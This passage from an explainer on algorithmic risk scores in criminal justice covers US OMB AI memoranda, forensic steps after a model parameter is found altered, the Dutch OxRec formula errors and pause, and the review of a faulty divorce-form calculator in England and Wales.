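*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the federal approach back to a decade of advocacy that led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint informed a memorandum on how agencies may use AI, which the Trump administration replaced with one that has the same origins. Both memoranda set minimum practices that agencies must follow.

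The current memorandum, M-25-21, applies practices such as testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards to "high-impact" AI. According to Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for certain decisions or actions. An agency could use these practices to justify daily hash checks, but the memorandum does not prescribe any.

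M-25-21 also does not cover most of the tools that resemble OxRec, because it applies to the executive branch. Federal probation officers work for the judiciary, and state courts are part of state governments. The memo would cover a federal prison agency that scores inmates.

Which requirements apply also depends on how an agency classifies its own systems. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the Environmental Protection Agency had changed an AI records system from high-impact to not high-impact, and that the agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy had reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses.

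OMB's M-26-04 covers federal purchases of language models. According to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, by Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, contracts must require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and agencies can terminate a contract if the vendor does not comply. A vendor could replace the model every week and still meet both requirements. An agency that wants to know which model it is using has to add its own terms, such as notice before every change, a signed hash for each version, and the right to send in an auditor.

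## What to do when a change is found

A court that finds a changed parameter has to keep the altered model away from new cases and find the people whose cases it has already affected. Restoring the approved file may take minutes. Finding those people can take months, and a hasty repair may destroy the evidence. The safest order is:

1. Copy the altered files, the settings table, the logs and, if possible, the contents of memory, and hash the copies. A restart erases memory, which may hold the only trace of the change. Someone outside the IT department should keep the copies, because the person responsible may work there.
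2. Stop the model, or replace it with a clean copy on another machine or a manual procedure.
3. Restore the approved version. If an intruder may have had administrator rights, reinstall the whole machine and replace passwords and signing keys first. If the approved version itself was wrong, restoring it brings the fault back, so the court needs to approve a corrected one.
4. Date the change. The last check that succeeded and the first that failed set the outer limits, and logs and backups can narrow them.
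5. Identify the affected decisions by replaying past cases.
6. Inform the people concerned and the judges, prosecutors and lawyers in their cases. People in custody and people awaiting a ruling come first.
7. Correct the score, then the advice that relied on it and, where a court orders it, the decision.

With a year of daily backups, a technician can find the day a file changed by hashing about nine copies, starting in the middle and halving the remaining period each time. This works only if the file changed once and stayed changed. A saboteur may switch a threshold back and forth, and an accidental fault can also come and go, as one in an English divorce form did. Hashing all 365 copies avoids this problem and takes little time for a small model.

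### Replaying past cases

An auditor replays a case by running its stored inputs through both the approved and the altered version and comparing both results with the one on file.

Suppose someone raised the parameter for unemployment in a logistic risk score from 0.35 to 1.04. The extra 0.69 doubles every unemployed person's predicted odds of reoffending. The thresholds are again 20% for medium risk and 50% for high risk, and the ten cases are invented.

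| Case | Date | Unemployed? | On file | Approved version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | yes | 30%, medium | 30%, medium | 46%, medium |
| 2 | 3 March | no | 18%, low | 18%, low | 18%, low |
| 3 | 5 March | yes | 21%, medium | 12%, low | 21%, medium |
| 4 | 6 March | yes | 40%, medium | 25%, medium | 40%, medium |
| 5 | 9 March | no | 55%, high | 55%, high | 55%, high |
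| 6 | 10 March | yes | 52%, high | 35%, medium | 52%, high |
| 7 | 11 March | yes | 75%, high | 60%, high | 75%, high |
| 8 | 12 March | yes | 15%, low | 8%, low | 15%, low |
| 9 | 13 March | yes | 57%, high | 40%, medium | 57%, high |
| 10 | 16 March | yes | 34%, medium | 15%, low | 26%, medium |

Cases 3, 6 and 9 received the wrong category, so they go at the top of the list. Cases 4, 7 and 8 kept their category, but their percentages were 7 to 15 points too high. They belong on a second list, because a judge may have read the percentage.

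The replay also helps to date the change. Case 1 matches the approved version and case 3 matches the altered one, so someone made the change between those two assessments. Case 2 doesn't narrow the period further, because both versions give an employed person the same result.

The result on file for case 10 matches neither version's output. A clerk may have corrected an answer after the assessment, so the stored inputs differ from those the model used, or a third version may have been running. Someone has to examine this file by hand. An auditor who compared only the two versions with each other would have missed the discrepancy.

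**Missing records limit what a replay can show.** In this example the auditor can manage without version numbers, because the percentages on file show which version produced them. If the court had stored only categories, the files for cases 1 and 4 would both contain "medium", and nobody could tell that one judge had seen a correct percentage and the other an inflated one.

The court can't rerun the calculations without the inputs, but an auditor may still be able to correct a risk score if the fault is in one known parameter. Suppose the fault doubled the odds for unemployed people. If a file gives a risk of 52% and another record shows that the person was unemployed, the auditor converts 52% into odds of 1.083, halves them and gets a risk of 35%. If nobody knows whether the person had a job, the correct risk could be either 35% or 52%.

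There is no such shortcut for a neural network. The court needs the exact document. For a language model, it also needs the standing instructions, the settings and several runs of each version, because the output varies. The vendor may have withdrawn the old model by then. If technicians have overwritten the altered file, the court can still compare its records with the approved version's results, but it can no longer search the altered weights for a backdoor.

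### How the Dutch probation service suspended OxRec

In July 2025 the Justice and Security Inspectorate told the boards of the three Dutch probation organisations about its first findings and warned them of the risks of using OxRec. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectorate calls on them to repair all the software faults as soon as possible, and to stop using OxRec temporarily if they can't do so quickly. It had not studied how a pause would affect the probation service's work, but understood from the service that the consequences would be severe.

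The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report became public. At the previous years' rate, it would have made about 25,000 assessments with the tool between the warning and the pause.

The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025, according to the government's response to the report, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The ministry mentions other adjustments but does not list them, so it is unclear whether they fixed another fault, which the swap had cancelled out for people detained for less than six months. If the service corrected only the swap, these people would have started to receive the wrong formula. In a population like that of the Dutch validation study, the share of people with the wrong formula would have fallen only from 54% to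 45%.

In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), member of parliament Struijs asks why nobody stopped the tool earlier. State secretary Van Bruggen replies that a pause affects the daily work of many probation officers, and that the service needed time to agree on new working methods that would protect the quality of its advice. The government did not think a responsible pause was possible before 12 February. Officers now assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and a colleague may review the result.

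**Stopping use of the model at once** is the right choice when nobody knows who changed it or how. An intruder who altered one parameter may still be able to alter others. Even if the change was an innocent error, each further prediction adds a case that someone may have to review, and there may be other faults. In February 2026 the probation service had not yet carried out the full check of the OxRec software that it promised to complete before using the tool again.

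Continuing to use a tool during repairs makes sense if stopping would be worse. Probation officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. If so, stopping abruptly could have made their advice worse. But the service also describes OxRec as merely a "mirror" for a professional judgement that officers form themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the podcast. A short pause would have done little harm unless officers needed the tool, in which case its errors probably influenced their advice.

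The service could also have taken a middle course by calculating correct percentages from the published formula in a separately checked spreadsheet while it prepared the pause. It could also have put a warning in every report. Repairs or new procedures can justify a delay of days or weeks, but seven months is hard to defend for a fault of this kind.

### What the Dutch government decided about past advice

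The government has not announced a review of old cases. The ministry regrets the errors but says nobody can establish afterwards whether they changed officers' advice, let alone the courts' decisions. It argues that the advice always rests on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct.

This is true, but it doesn't prevent the service from finding out whose score was wrong. The Inspectorate writes that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data collected since 2018, which suggests that the inputs still exist. If they do, the service could run them through the corrected tool and list everyone who received the wrong category. The list would not prove that the error changed anyone's sentence, but it would show which files to examine more closely.

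The stakes justify the work. Probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note to the state secretary. The Inspectorate cites research by VU Amsterdam in which OxRec and a person's criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgements.

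In Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), the government says it knows of no demonstrable case of unjustly heavier punishment. This proves little, because there is no sign that anyone has recalculated the old scores.

The government promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026. As of early December, no report appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the service has started using OxRec again.

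### Two faulty forms in England and Wales

An error in a divorce form led to a much more thorough search. Divorcing spouses in England and Wales use Form E to disclose their finances to each other and the court. The calculator in an online version failed to subtract certain debts, so a person with £300,000 in assets and £80,000 in such debts would have appeared to be worth £300,000 instead of £220,000.

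Family law expert Nicola Matheson-Durrant spotted the fault in December 2015, according to Engadget's *Software error overinflates thousands of UK divorce settlements* (2015). The Ministry of Justice put a corrected form online four days after it learned of the problem. But officials did not immediately recognise the wider implications, as Vara, then a justice minister, told parliament in *Family Justice* (2016). Vara ordered an investigation when he heard about the fault two days later.

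Early reports dated the error to April 2014. The investigation found that an earlier version, online from April 2011 to January 2012, had contained it too. Court staff then took about five weeks to review all 36,527 cases with a Form E from the two periods, and found a wrong total in 3,638.

Of these cases, 1,403 were still open, so staff could alert the courts before they made final orders. In the other 2,235, Vara instructed the courts service to write to everyone involved. The letters explained the error, said it might have affected the outcome, and told people how to ask a court to change or cancel the order. Family Law's *New Forms D650 and D651 to tackle HMCTS errors* (2016) reports that officials created special application forms and charged no fee.

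The courts service, HMCTS, also published the notice *Divorce form information* and an email address for anyone who was worried. 51 people had written by 21 January 2016. Without the file review, those emails could have identified at most 51 of the 3,638 cases, or 1.4%.

While looking for the cause, officials found the same fault in an old version of Form E1, which people use in other financial proceedings, such as some child support claims. Michael Gove, then justice secretary, reported the results to a parliamentary committee in a letter, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*.

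| | Form E | Form E1 | OxRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the fault | An outside expert | Officials investigating Form E | The Inspectorate |
| Past cases checked | 36,527 | 459 | No review announced |
| Wrong figures found | 3,638 | 3 | Every percentage, according to the Inspectorate |
| How people learned of it | Letters, public notice, warnings to courts in open cases | Letters, public announcement | Public report |
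| Special way to reopen a case | Free application | Free application | None announced |

Officials in England and Wales couldn't know whether the error had changed a particular settlement, because Form E is only part of the evidence and later information often replaces it. They wrote to people anyway and let them decide whether to apply to the court. It is unclear how many orders the courts then changed.

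The Dutch service would have far more cases to check than court staff in England and Wales, who had to review thousands of files. But if the inputs are stored electronically, a program could replay them all in minutes.

### What a defendant can ask for

A defendant can start by asking which version produced the score. The version's hash and approval date help show whether it was the approved one. The change log for the surrounding weeks may show that someone altered a threshold and later restored it. If the log contains security details, the court can let an independent expert read it.

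A recalculation is often the most useful request, and for OxRec a defence lawyer can do a rough one from the advice report alone. Suppose a report from before the autumn of 2025 gives a non-detainee with no drug problem a 52% risk of any reoffending within two years. The software used the detainee formula, so the lawyer first works backwards to the sum of facts, assuming that the program added nothing for length of detention:

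$$\frac{1}{0.8604}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.48}{\ln 0.4450}\right) = -0.114$$

The lawyer then puts this sum into the correct formula:

$$1 - 0.5612^{\exp(0.7741 \times -0.114)} = 0.41$$

The risk should have been 41%, which is medium, not high. In a pending case, the lawyer can give the judge the corrected figure.

Getting a new hearing is harder, because the defendant usually has to show that the error could have affected the ruling. A ruling that mentions a "high" risk helps the defendant if the correct category was medium. A small error in a percentage that the judge never mentioned is much weaker evidence.

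The closest well-known rulings are about secret formulas and faulty evidence rather than altered risk scores. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence although he could not see how the COMPAS score weighed his answers. The court required warnings about the score's limits, but it based its decision partly on his being able to check his answers. Checking answers would not have exposed the OxRec faults, because the percentage could be wrong even if every answer was right.

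Other defendants have obtained more. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court granted the defence in a murder case access, under a confidentiality order, to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures. In 2018 the state's supreme court ruled breath tests from improperly calibrated machines inadmissible and ordered the state to notify the more than 20,000 people affected. In England, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions of former post office workers in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to disclose problems with its Horizon accounting software.

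Dutch defendants whose sentences are final have a harder task. The Supreme Court can reopen a case because of new facts, but generally only if they point to an acquittal, an end to the prosecution or a conviction under a less serious provision. The prospect of a lighter sentence for the same offence is not enough. A special procedure like the one for Form E would therefore probably require a change in the law.

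The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. This right may not help here, because Bijlsma and colleagues consider it unsettled whether OxRec is AI at all, and because the right concerns decisions by the organisation that uses the system. The probation service uses OxRec, but the court passes sentence.
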